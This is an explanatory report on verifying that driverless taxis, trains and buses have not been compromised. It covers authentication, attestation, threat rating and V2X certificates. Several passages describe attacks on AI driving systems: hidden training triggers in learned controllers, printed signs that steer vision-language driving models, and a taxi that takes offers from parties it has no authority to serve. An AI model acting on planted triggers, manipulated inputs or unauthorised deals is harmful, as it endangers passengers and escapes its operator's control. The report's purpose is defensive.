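# How to verify that an autonomous transport system has not been compromised

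## What makes an autonomous vehicle legitimate or compromised

An autonomous transport system is a car, train, ship or aircraft whose software senses the surroundings, chooses a path and operates the controls without a human driver. Checking such a system for compromise means collecting evidence that it still acts only for the people and organizations entitled to direct it. This draws on computer security, which deals with who may give orders to a machine, and safety engineering, which deals with machines that break. Autonomous vehicles need both because an onlooker usually cannot tell whether a problem comes from an unauthorized command or a malfunction.

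Take a driverless taxi with a passenger aboard. Halfway through the trip it leaves its planned route, drives a few streets and stops at a place that nobody put into the booking. At least eight explanations fit:

- The police or fire service ordered it away. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic order to clear an area, and the manufacturers must direct their cars out within two minutes. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of the emergency provisions to 1 July 2026.
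- A remote assistant, a human who advises the vehicle from a distance while it keeps control of its own driving, suggested the detour.
- The passenger asked for it.
- Something broke: a sensor, a map, a line of code.
- Someone altered the taxi's software.
- Someone posed as the operator and sent a forged command.
- Someone put up a deceptive sign.
- Someone struck a bargain with the taxi, and an offer or a threat changed its decision.

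Following police orders, remote advice and passenger requests is ordinary service. A broken sensor is a malfunction. Altered software, forged commands, deceptive signs and bargains are compromises because the taxi then acts for someone not entitled to direct it in that matter.

All eight look the same from the pavement, and they may look the same in the taxi's own data. Chen (2022), in *Context-Aware Detection and Resolution of Data Anomalies for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that any component fault has an equivalent data-manipulation attack. For example, a speed sensor that reads 10 km/h too low because it is worn produces the same numbers as one that an attacker has set to do so. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, argue that for small power generators, physical measurements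 alone are far from enough to distinguish faults from attacks, so they combine the measurements with computer logs. For drones, *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes MAYDAY, a crash-analysis tool that compares the flight path with firmware logs to distinguish pilot error, outside disturbances and bugs. A strange route is therefore a reason to investigate, but finding the cause requires records of who sent what and which software was running.

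### Two questions that define legitimacy

The diverted taxi is behaving legitimately if the instruction came from a principal entitled to give it and the system carried it out as designed. A principal here is a person or body, such as the vehicle's operator, its passenger or the police, that is entitled to give the vehicle some kinds of instruction.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) divides the question of whether someone is entitled to what they request into two parts. Authentication answers "Who said this?", and authorisation answers "Who is trusted to access this?". A guard checks every request by identifying its source and then consulting a list of who may do what. On the taxi's list, the passenger might be allowed to change the destination but not to raise the top speed, and the police might be allowed to order the taxi off a street but not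 to choose its next passenger.

Working out the source is hard because a person never reaches a computer directly. A tap on a phone, a radio message and a voice in the cabin are all channels, and the guard has to decide whom each channel "speaks for". In the framework of Lampson and colleagues, a channel speaks for a person if the computer may treat whatever arrives on it as that person's own statement. This relation can be limited to certain subjects, and it gets weaker when it runs through intermediaries. California's emergency orders go to the manufacturer, which then directs its cars, so the taxi receives a message in which the manufacturer quotes an official. Lampson and colleagues treat quoting as a separate operation because whoever is quoting could be mistaken or lying. A hoaxer who fooled the manufacturer's duty desk would divert the taxi with a genuine message from the manufacturer.

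A vehicle can behave as designed and still fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways for a system to fail: it departs from its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Suppose the taxi obeys an order to clear the area and drops a passenger with a broken leg three streets short of the hospital, because no designer thought of that case. The taxi is still legitimate in the sense used here, which covers authority and faithful execution but not the quality of the design.

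Some stops don't follow a new instruction. A vehicle that cannot continue is normally built to seek a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. A taxi that pulls over because its camera has failed is following a standing instruction from its operator, so the stop is legitimate despite the malfunction.

### Why safe and authorised are different properties

Both questions are separate from whether anyone got hurt, because a system can be safe without having integrity, and vice versa. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and integrity as the absence of improper alterations to the system. In a security setting, they take "improper" to mean "unauthorised".

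A compromised taxi can still drive impeccably. A kidnapper who forges a command can have it signal at every turn, keep to the speed limit and park in his garage. Conversely, a vehicle can drive dangerously after a wrong answer from someone authorised to give it, and this has already happened on a public road. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a remote assistant answered "No" when a Waymo car asked whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes such answers as advice that the driving system can use or reject. All seven companies questioned by US senator Edward Markey claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) thinks the school bus case casts doubt on that.

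An operator therefore cannot offer one kind of evidence in place of the other. A clean crash record is very weak evidence against a hijacking, and proof that an order was genuine does not show that the order was sound.

### Four kinds of compromise

One form of compromise is an altered system, in which someone has changed the vehicle's programs, its hardware or the parameters of its driving model. This can happen on the road or long before. Avižienis and colleagues list trapdoors and logic bombs planted during development, as well as viruses that arrive in service. A model trained from data can also have a hidden trigger, an input pattern planted during training. The model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when the pattern appears in its input.

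With a **forged command**, the vehicle runs exactly the software the operator approved but receives a false order. The simplest case is an outsider posing as the dispatcher. Avižienis and colleagues also count operators and administrators who exceed their rights as intruders. A dispatcher who uses a real login to send the taxi to a friend's address therefore belongs in this category too, although nothing in the message is strictly forged.

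An attacker can **manipulate the vehicle's input**, changing what it senses or reads while leaving its software and command channels alone. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to attack vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and answer in text. DriveLM, a research driving system, correctly stopped for pedestrians when they showed it a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when they changed the sign's colours and kept the word. By searching systematically over wording, colour, size and placement, they reached success rates of up to 81.8% against DriveLM in simulation, and 87% or more in trials with a real robotic vehicle. These were research systems, so the figures don't estimate how a commercial taxi would fare, but they show that this kind of attack is possible without any break-in.

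Signs complicate the definition of legitimacy because a vehicle is supposed to follow many of them. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three identical "TURN RIGHT" signs: one leads around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park, and one was placed by an attacker to send the car off a cliff. The software receives all three as pixels, with no indication of who put them there. The vehicle cannot safely treat all such signs the same way, because it would hit the roadblock if it ignored them and go off the cliff if it followed them.

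**A bargain.** An offer, a threat or an argument can change a vehicle's decision even when its sensors are accurate and every message it receives is genuine. Suppose the taxi's software can negotiate charging slots and pick-up points with other companies' software, and a shopping centre offers a fee for each passenger dropped at its door. The stop is legitimate if the operator permitted such deals and the passenger agreed to them. Otherwise, the taxi is compromised, because it is serving the shopping centre's interests without permission. Only a system that can weigh offers can be compromised this way, so a train controller that only keeps its distance from the train in front is not at risk.

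In all four cases, unlike in a malfunction, someone is making the system do what they want without having the right to. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two by malicious intent, which no sensor on the taxi can measure. An attack from outside also usually needs a vulnerability inside, typically an honest programming mistake, so a bug and an attack can both be behind the same stop. Operators still have to tell attacks from malfunctions as well as they can, because the responses differ. A worn sensor needs a workshop, while an attacker who has compromised one taxi may be at work on the rest of the fleet.

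### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing one comma in the file changes the digest completely, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. An operator who keeps the digest of the approved driving software can use it to recognise that software later.

Digital signatures build on this. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, gives each signer two matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Suppose the operator wants to send the taxi to depot B. Its server computes the digest of the message, combines the digest with the private key to produce a signature, and sends the signature with the message. The taxi computes the digest of the message it receives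 and uses the operator's public key to check that digest against the signature. If anyone changed B to C on the way, the check fails. NIST's *Digital Signatures* says that a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody has modified it since. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret, because anyone who steals it can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the operator's.

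The taxi must also verify that the public key belongs to the operator. It can do this with a certificate, a short document that ties a key to a name and is signed by an authority whose public key the taxi already holds. Certificates can be stored on untrusted computers because tampering would invalidate the signature. Revoking a certificate is harder, because a stolen key keeps working until the taxi receives notice of the theft. Lampson and colleagues limit how long the taxi may rely on a certificate before fetching a fresh one. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time a stolen key can be used, but they increase network traffic and can leave the taxi without a current certificate when it is in a tunnel and cannot reach the source.

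Driving software runs in stages. Cameras, radar and laser scanners sense the road, and a perception stage turns their signals into objects such as lanes and pedestrians. A planning stage then chooses a path, and a control stage converts it into steering and braking. An error in an early stage affects every later one. Neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a large set of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. A network that steers the vehicle is called a learned controller. Some research systems use one model for nearly all the stages. DriveLM, for example, answers questions such as "Is there a pedestrian?" and then produces the driving commands.

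Proving which software a vehicle is running is a separate task from verifying how that software behaves. A cryptographic hash identifies a neural network's exact weights, but it can't be used to predict what the network will do at an unusual junction.

### What each check can catch

Operators have several main checks. Authentication confirms who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. In remote attestation, the vehicle's computer proves to another computer which software it is running, typically by sending signed digests. This relies on a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or code that operators must assume is sound because all later checks depend on it. Controller verification is an attempt to prove that a learned controller follows a stated rule, such as never steering off the road under certain conditions. In hostile testing, engineers attack the system themselves to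 find weaknesses before real attackers do.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a common way to monitor a vehicle in service. Engineers build a model of normal driving, and an alarm sounds when the vehicle departs from it. A taxi that smoothly leaves its route and stops in a legal parking bay may never trigger the alarm, even if it has been compromised.

Suppose the operator of the diverted taxi finds a validly signed order in the log, and attestation matches the approved software. Those results rule out a crude forgery and any change to the attested software since approval. The cause could still be a stolen key, a corrupt dispatcher or a trigger planted before approval. If the log held no order, the operator would instead suspect a sign, a bargain or a fault, and neither authentication nor attestation would help much to tell them apart. The table assumes that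 each check works as intended.

| | Authentication | Attestation | Controller verification | Hostile testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altered system** | Partly: rejects an unsigned update, misses changes already on board | Yes for changes after approval; no for a trigger planted before it | Partly: can expose a broken rule in the model examined, not in one swapped in later | Partly: finds a trigger only if a test happens to set it off | Partly: catches abnormal driving, misses a diversion that looks normal |
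| **Forged command** | Yes, unless the sender has a stolen key or is an insider | No: the approved software is running | No: the controller is doing its job | Partly: finds channels that accept unsigned orders | Partly: flags an order that breaks the usual pattern |
| **Manipulated input** | No for signs and scenery; yes for forged radio messages that should carry a signature | No | Partly: covers only the input changes in the proof | Partly: finds weaknesses to the tricks tried | Partly: works when sensors or maps disagree |
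| **Bargain** | Partly: identifies who made the offer, not whether the taxi may accept | No | Partly: only if the limits on deals are written as rules it can check | Partly: finds the offers and threats that sway it, among those tried | Partly: catches a breach of route or spending limits, misses a deal inside them |

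## Listing who can command the vehicle and how it could be turned

To explain the taxi's unplanned stop, the operator has to know who could have caused it. Before the taxi carries its first passenger, the operator should list every party that can change what the vehicle does and every channel each party could use. The list should include not only obvious parties, such as the passenger and the police, but also ones that are easy to forget, such as the company that wrote the modem's software.

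### The command inventory

Each entry needs to state what the party is allowed to change and what it could change if it ignored its limits. Wherever a party could change more than it is allowed to, someone could turn the vehicle. The table gives these entries for a driverless taxi of ordinary design; a real fleet would need more rows.

| Party | Channel | Entitled to change | Could change if it ignored its limits |
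|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Phone app, cabin screen, voice | Destination and stops | Whatever the account permits, from any phone logged in to it |
| Dispatcher | Operator's server | Pick-ups, routes, withdrawal from service | Every route in the fleet |
| Remote assistant | Assistance link | Nothing directly: gives advice about a confusing scene | The path, if the driving software accepts bad advice |
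| Police and fire service | Electronic order through the manufacturer, hand signals | Whether the taxi may stay in an area | The destination, if the manufacturer's duty desk forwards orders unchecked |
| Manufacturer | Update server | Software, with approved updates | Every program on board |
| Suppliers | Chips, code and maps inside the manufacturer's product | Their own component | Anything their component can reach |
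| Workshop | Diagnostic port | Parts and calibration | Any unit on the internal network |
| Road authority | Signs, traffic lights, roadside transmitters | Speed, lane, right of way | The route, through a false signal |
| Charging company | Charging post | Charging rate | Whether the taxi can leave with enough charge |
| Other companies' software | Negotiation messages | Only what the operator has agreed to | Stops and pick-up points, if the taxi accepts offers |

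An operator can fill in such a table using both the paperwork (contracts, user accounts and certificates) and the vehicle itself, where an engineer lists every antenna, port, SIM card and sensor and records what passes through each. Any connection found in the vehicle but not in the paperwork needs an explanation. There are likely to be several, since *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 cloud platforms per connected car. The paper also notes that networks inside cars typically trust every connected device by default, which is why the workshop's row shows such wide access.

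The list needs a separate row for each intermediary, such as the duty desk that passes on police orders. It should also include the satellite receiver, because a false position signal can move the taxi without anyone giving it an order.

Some companies sell the ability to stop a vehicle remotely. According to OKDiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors says its OnStar service can slow a stolen vehicle to idle speed and block it from restarting, and that authorised fleet managers can disable vehicles remotely. If a taxi company buys such a feature for theft recovery, someone with the right login can also use it to strand a passenger.

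The operator of the diverted taxi can use the inventory to identify which logs to collect: those of the dispatch server, the assistance desk, the passenger app and the update server. The inventory doesn't show which channel somebody used to divert the taxi, and it won't lead the operator to the log of a channel nobody knew about.

### Where researchers find the weaknesses

Wang and colleagues have the best public data on which entries deserve attention first. They ran eight hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, with 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. In each competition, which lasted about 15 days, teams received a car and its phone app but no technical documentation. They then had to repeat their attack on a second car of the same model without any legitimate access, which ruled out attacks that work only for someone who already has the owner's account.

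The organisers received 890 reports, including those that researchers submitted outside the competitions. They checked these on real vehicles, discarded duplicates and confirmed 649 exploitable flaws.

Wang and colleagues found 245 of them (37.8%) in the cloud platforms that handle remote control, updates and logins. Another 208 (32.0%) were in the entertainment system, the computer behind the dashboard screen, and 66 were in phone apps. The communication unit that receives and verifies remote commands had only 28, and charging posts had 10.

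The most common weakness was poor authorisation, with 236 cases (36.4%). Most of these were systems that let people in without the proper permission (135) or had weak passwords (75). Another 112 cases were leaks of sensitive information. The teams found only two ways to forge a software upgrade. Wang and colleagues conclude that the industry's main problem is neglect of basic security practice rather than an inability to stop advanced attacks. Some of the cars still had known flaws for which fixes had existed since 2017. An operator with a limited budget should probably check who can log in to the dispatch server before commissioning a study of unusual radio attacks.

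More than half the flaws (55.16%) were low-risk. Nine were critical, mainly because a single flaw affected every car of a model or brand, or more than 300,000 vehicles. Four of those nine were in cloud platforms, where an intruder may gain control of a whole fleet of taxis rather than the single taxi a thief gets by defeating a door lock.

Wang and colleagues judged that 38% of the flaws could lead to "control hijacking", which they define as unauthorised control of critical functions such as steering or braking. Yet they linked only 1.5% to driving accidents. These figures are hard to reconcile if hijacking usually meant control of the steering, so the 38% probably includes many flaws that give an attacker only lesser control.

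The results also apply only partly to driverless taxis. Three quarters of the cars had level 2 automation, which requires constant human supervision, and none was above level 3. The study covers software flaws and includes no confirmed case in the sensors, so it offers no guidance on deceptive signs. The teams could report only what they had the skill to find in about two weeks, and their finding a flaw does not show that a criminal has exploited it.

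### An outsider, an accused manufacturer and an open door

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a laptop to take over a Jeep Cherokee miles away on an American highway, driven by a journalist who had agreed to the experiment. They reached the entertainment system over the mobile network, and that system was connected to the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. They ran the wipers and the air conditioning, then cut the transmission so that the Jeep lost speed in traffic. They later disabled the brakes in a car park. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

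A command inventory for that Jeep would have listed the entertainment system as entitled to change "music and navigation". The last column of that row should have included the transmission and the brakes. Outsiders have kept finding similar gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which an authorisation flaw let researchers control Kia cars remotely, knowing only the number plate. Combs, in *Driverless vehicles are now in hackers' crosshairs*, reports that David Colombo, aged 19, told officials in 2022 that he had hacked 25 Teslas across 13 countries.

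In Poland, the manufacturer Newag is under suspicion. Its Impuls regional trains would not run after visits to independent workshops and displayed fault messages. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), a railway company called in SPS, an independent workshop, and Dragon Sector, an ethical hacking group. Both groups analysed the software and reported that some trains contained instructions to lock themselves under certain conditions. One alleged mechanism counted the days a train stood idle, and another used GPS to recognise the independent workshops. RAILTARGET describes a further alleged function that would stop a train after one million kilometres.

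Newag denies programming locks into its trains to punish the use of other workshops, and accuses the hackers and SPS of unlawfully interfering with the software. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that Newag had sued in Warsaw and that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and compensation for the trains' downtime. According to Spider's Web, Newag was pursuing two suits as of March 2026: one in Warsaw for more than 6.4 million złoty, over copyright and unfair competition, and one in Gdańsk for more than 5.1 million, mainly over damage to its reputation. Poland's competition authority had also opened an inquiry into the company's practices. *Newag admits*, by Woźniak, reports that Newag has conceded that Dragon Sector did not modify the trains' software. This concession weakens the complaint about interference but doesn't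 establish who put the locks there or why.

If the allegations are true, the lock was hard to detect because it looked like a malfunction, complete with a fault message, and was part of the manufacturer's own software. Comparing that software with the manufacturer's approved version would have revealed nothing, so somebody had to read the program. Operators who list the manufacturer as a trusted party in the inventory should therefore write down what they trust it with, since supplying the software doesn't entitle a company to decide where the owner gets a train repaired.

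In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator in Oslo, tested how two electric buses communicated by isolating them from outside signals inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL could not receive software updates over the air. A new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could, and its mobile connection, which used a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, though the case involved no known misuse. The cameras had no internet connection, so Ruter ruled out image transmission from the buses.

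RSIS (2026) reports that Yutong called this "technically impossible". The company said that its update system had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that it updated buses only with the operator's explicit approval. Yutong also said in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025) that its European buses do not support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking and comply with UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity.

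Much of Yutong's reply doesn't address Ruter's point. Someone could disable a bus by cutting its battery power, without being able to steer it. The two sides do seem to disagree about propulsion, since Ruter found a route to the power supply and Yutong says no link to propulsion exists. Yutong's promise to ask the operator first is a rule about conduct and doesn't remove the technical capability.

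There is no sign that anybody has used such access. Thubron, in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*, notes that Ruter did not report any evidence of Yutong trying to control the buses. A paper from the Copenhagen municipality (Københavns Kommune) says the Danish civil protection agency knew of no case of someone deactivating an electric bus. Remote access is also not limited to one country's manufacturers. The consultancy EY assessed buses from several Chinese and European makers for Movia, Copenhagen's transport agency. Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026) reports that EY found real but manageable risks in remote connections, updates and driver assistance, and no grounds for treating Chinese buses as less secure in general.

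A bus's brand is a poor guide to its channels. Yutong's British dealer told routeone that since 2025 it has updated buses only in person. Singapore's transport authority says that its existing Yutong buses do not support over-the-air updates, according to The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. An operator therefore needs an inventory of the channels on the version it runs, and has to redo it when an update adds a feature.

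### Rating the threats with ISO/SAE 21434

The inventory for a whole fleet can have hundreds of entries, too many to fix at once. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment for ranking them.

The analyst starts with an asset, which is something whose loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause harm. A damage scenario describes that harm, and a threat scenario describes how the asset could be compromised to cause it. An attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker would take. The analyst rates the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The analyst also rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. Combining the two ratings gives a risk value from 1 to 5. The organisation then decides whether to avoid the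 risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or retain it.

The following row covers a forged reroute command to the taxi. The ratings are illustrative judgments for an imaginary operator.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Asset** | The reroute command, which must keep its integrity |
| **Damage scenario** | The taxi takes its passenger to a place chosen by a kidnapper |
| **Impact** | Severe, because of the danger to the passenger |
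| **Threat scenario** | The taxi accepts a reroute order from someone with no authority to give it |
| **Attack path A** | The attacker uses a dispatcher's stolen login, and the operator's own server sends the order |
| **Attack path B** | The attacker sends a forged order straight to the taxi without having the operator's signing key |
| **Feasibility** | Path A: high. Path B: very low |
| **Risk** | 5, because of path A |
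| **Treatment** | Reduce: a second person, with a separate login, must approve any reroute while a passenger is aboard |
| **Risk after treatment** | 3 |

One scoring method in the standard's guidance adds up points for five things the attacker needs: time, expertise, knowledge of the system, a window of opportunity and equipment. A higher total means a harder attack. A total of 13 or less counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

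Suppose an attacker on path A needs up to a month (4 points), proficient skills (3), restricted information about the operator (3), easy access (1) and only standard equipment (0). The total is 11, so feasibility is high. Path B might need up to six months (17), an expert (6), confidential information (7), a moderately difficult opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4), for a total of 38. In the standard's example matrix, severe damage with high feasibility gives a risk of 5. The easier path determines the risk, so better cryptography on the radio link would not lower it for this row.

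Requiring a second approver makes path A harder because the attacker must get past two people's logins and know the approval procedure. That might raise the total to 4 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 21. Feasibility then falls to low and the risk to 3. A second approver also helps against a dispatcher who misuses a genuine login. It does little against a hoax police order that fools both approvers, so that attack needs its own row.

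The score is less exact than it looks, because a job of up to one month gets 4 points and a slightly longer one gets 17. Two reasonable analysts whose estimates differ by a week can therefore end up with different priorities. It helps to also calculate the score with the pessimistic estimate and see whether the ranking changes.

Treating the risk can also have drawbacks. Ruter chose to reduce its risk with firewalls and a delay on incoming signals, which lets it inspect updates before they reach the bus. Removing the SIM card would come closer to avoiding the risk altogether, but a Helsinki transport manager told MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* that cutting the connection also ends remote diagnostics and may affect warranty repairs. Disconnecting a driverless taxi would be worse, because the taxi would lose its remote assistants and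 could no longer receive an emergency order to leave an area.

The standard deals with the vehicle's electronics and their interfaces, so a manufacturer's analysis may barely cover the operator's dispatch office. Of the flaws Wang and colleagues found, 49.5% were outside the vehicle. The operator has to extend the analysis to its own servers and staff. Rail, ship and aircraft operators can use the same steps, even though the standard was written for road vehicles.

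AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make these scores obsolete. Reverse engineering and code auditing each contributed to 260 of the flaws in the Chinese study, and penetration testing to 249. The competitions ended in April 2024, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker would need with a current agent. Suppose an attack takes an expert three months, with public information, easy access and standard equipment. It scores 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24, so its feasibility is low. If an agent allowed a merely proficient attacker to finish in three weeks, the score would drop to 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 8, and feasibility would be high. For severe damage, the risk would rise from 3 to 5 without any change to the taxi. This example is hypothetical, and there are no measured figures from the Jeep, Newag and Yutong cases to replace it, because none of them involved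 an AI agent. Operators should still redo the time and expertise scores whenever the available agents improve markedly, instead of waiting for the next vehicle model.

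## Authenticating commands, messages and position

Each channel in the inventory needs a way to tell a genuine sender from an impostor. The operator can require a signature on every order that comes through its own servers. Messages from other people's cars are harder to check, because the taxi has had no earlier contact with the sender and may have less than a second to react.

### One signed message from key to verdict

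Suppose a car two places ahead of the taxi brakes hard, but a lorry between them blocks the taxi's view. If the car and the taxi both have V2X (vehicle-to-everything) radio, the taxi can detect the braking before its cameras show it. The car broadcasts its time, position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American system for making such messages trustworthy.

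The process begins with enrolment, usually long before the car meets the taxi. A configuration manager confirms to an enrolment authority that this type of radio unit has passed certification. The authority then issues an enrolment certificate, which the unit uses to identify itself. The unit also receives the root authorities' certificates so it can check other vehicles' messages.

The car never broadcasts this passport, because anyone with a few receivers could use a permanent identity to track its owner. It uses the passport only to request pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. Brecht and colleagues propose giving each car at least 20 of these for each week, valid only during that week, with a supply covering one to three years. The car switches between the current week's certificates, for example every five minutes.

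To send the braking message, the car computes a digest and signs it with the private key of its current pseudonym certificate. The signed message uses the IEEE 1609.2 format and has four fields: the hash function used, the content, a reference to the sender's certificate, and the signature (Chen, 2026, *Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI*). The digest covers the certificate as well as the content, so an attacker cannot attach her own certificate to a message that someone else signed.

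The taxi then makes these checks:

1. It follows the chain of certificates from the car's pseudonym up to a root authority it already trusts.
2. It confirms that the certificate is valid this week and permits this kind of message.
3. It looks for the certificate on the revocation list.
4. It recomputes the digest and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. It checks that the message is recent, because a recording of yesterday's message still has a valid signature.

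If every check succeeds, the taxi has verified that a certified unit signed this message and that nobody has changed it since, but not which car sent it or whether that car is really braking.

### Privacy against traceability

Pseudonyms protect attackers as well as honest drivers. If a false braking warning caused the unplanned stop, the taxi's log would contain a properly signed message from an unknown sender. The system has to let an authority identify and exclude that sender without letting anyone routinely track honest drivers.

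Brecht and colleagues divide the knowledge needed to link a car to its certificates among separate organisations. The registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates but cannot read the certificates it passes on. The pseudonym authority creates the certificates but doesn't know which car receives them. In the trial version, the registration authority also collects 10,000 requests, or a day's worth if that comes first, and shuffles them before sending them on.

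The cryptography behind this is called butterfly key expansion. The car chooses a secret number *a* and sends the registration authority *A* = *a*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to compute *a* from *A*. The car also sends a function *f* that produces a different number for each certificate. For certificate *n*, the registration authority computes the public key *B* = *A* + *f*(*n*)·*G*. Only the car can compute the matching private key, *a* + *f*(*n*), because only the car has *a*.

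The registration authority could still recognise *B* on the road. To prevent this, the pseudonym authority adds a random number *c*, which turns the public key into *B* + *c*·*G*, and sends *c* to the car in encrypted form. The car's private key becomes *a* + *f*(*n*) + *c*. This way, one short request can produce thousands of certificates that neither authority can link to the car on its own.

Revocation has to reverse this anonymity for a single car. Two linkage authorities each start with a random seed for the car and hash each week's seed to get the next. Each certificate contains a combination of values derived from the two seeds. To exclude the car from week 30, the system publishes both seeds for that week. Every receiver can then compute the values for week 30 and all later weeks and reject the matching certificates. This avoids listing every certificate, which would take up to 20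 × 52 × 3 = 3,120 entries for a car with a three-year stock. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the car's journeys up to week 29 stay private.

Excluding a dangerous sender takes the cooperation of the pseudonym authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities. This protects against a corrupt employee at one of them, but probably also makes exclusion slower. The design also requires receivers with little memory to store only 10,000 revocation entries, enough for one vehicle in 30,000 in a system of 300 million.

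Having 20 certificates valid at once also lets an attacker who breaks into one radio unit pose as 20 cars. Shorter validity periods would prevent this, but an earlier trial with five-minute certificates needed 105,120 of them per car per year. That many are expensive to store, and most of them go unused because the car is parked.

### The American and European systems in 2026

According to Chen, the American, European and Chinese systems now have fully compatible certificate formats, and their signed messages can also be aligned. Their defaults and procedures still differ. The companion standard IEEE 1609.2.1 covers how devices obtain certificates, and its 2022 edition replaced the version from IEEE (2020).

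| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default signature** | ECDSA with the curve NIST P-256 | ECDSA with the curve Brainpool P-256 | SM2 |
| **Who checks the enrolment certificate** | Registration authority | Enrolment authority, when the authorisation authority asks it | Pseudonymous registration authority |
| **Public key in the certificate** | Receiver has to reconstruct it | Included | Included |

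When Chen ran all three on the same kind of in-vehicle unit, the American messages took longer to verify because of the reconstruction step, and the Chinese messages took longer to sign.

The bigger difference is who sets the rules. In the EU, the European Commission's central contact point publishes the list of trusted root authorities. Other root authorities can join the list alongside the Commission's own pilot, according to European Commission (2021) slides. The contact point's website was still labelled a pilot in July 2026, and the Commission does not guarantee that its data is accurate. In North America, 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no common certificate policy for the US or Canada, and found that the policies a few providers had written for themselves were incomplete. The January 2017 US proposal to require V2X in new cars never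 became a mandate.

Two American operators could therefore both follow IEEE 1609.2 and still reject each other's messages because they trust different roots. A taxi operator should ask its supplier which roots are installed, who audits them and when the audits expire. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* gives 27 February 2026 as the expiry date for Volkswagen's root authority and August 2028 for that of Integrity Security Services. Volkswagen may have renewed elsewhere, since the list includes only certificates that customers agreed to publish.

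Europe also handles revocation differently. Its certificate policy relies mainly on refusing new pseudonym certificates to a misbehaving car, without broadcasting a list of the old ones. The car can therefore keep sending acceptable messages for up to three months, until its existing certificates run out.

### Signed but false

An attacker can send a false message without breaking any cryptography. He can tamper with his own car's radio unit, or with the sensors that feed it, and the unit will sign the false data.

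*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows how an attacker who controls one vehicle could disrupt traffic lights by sending correctly signed messages with a false speed and position. The paper studies a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that uses vehicles' broadcasts to predict when each vehicle will reach the junction, then sets the lights to minimise the total delay. By reporting data that implied a late arrival, the attacker's vehicle could make the system hold a green light for it while cars queued on the other roads.

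In simulations, this one vehicle made traffic 23.4% worse than without the smart signals. In the most severe jams, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. Every message at the junction passed authentication, but a taxi company's passengers would still have been stuck in those jams.

Brecht and colleagues knew about this kind of attack, but the risk assessment they describe covered only applications that warn a human driver. In that assessment, hacking the certificate system posed no direct risk to life because the driver would still decide whether to brake. That reasoning doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to ignore a false warning. The taxi's designers should limit what an unconfirmed V2X message can do, for example by letting it slow the taxi gently but never make it swerve into another lane.

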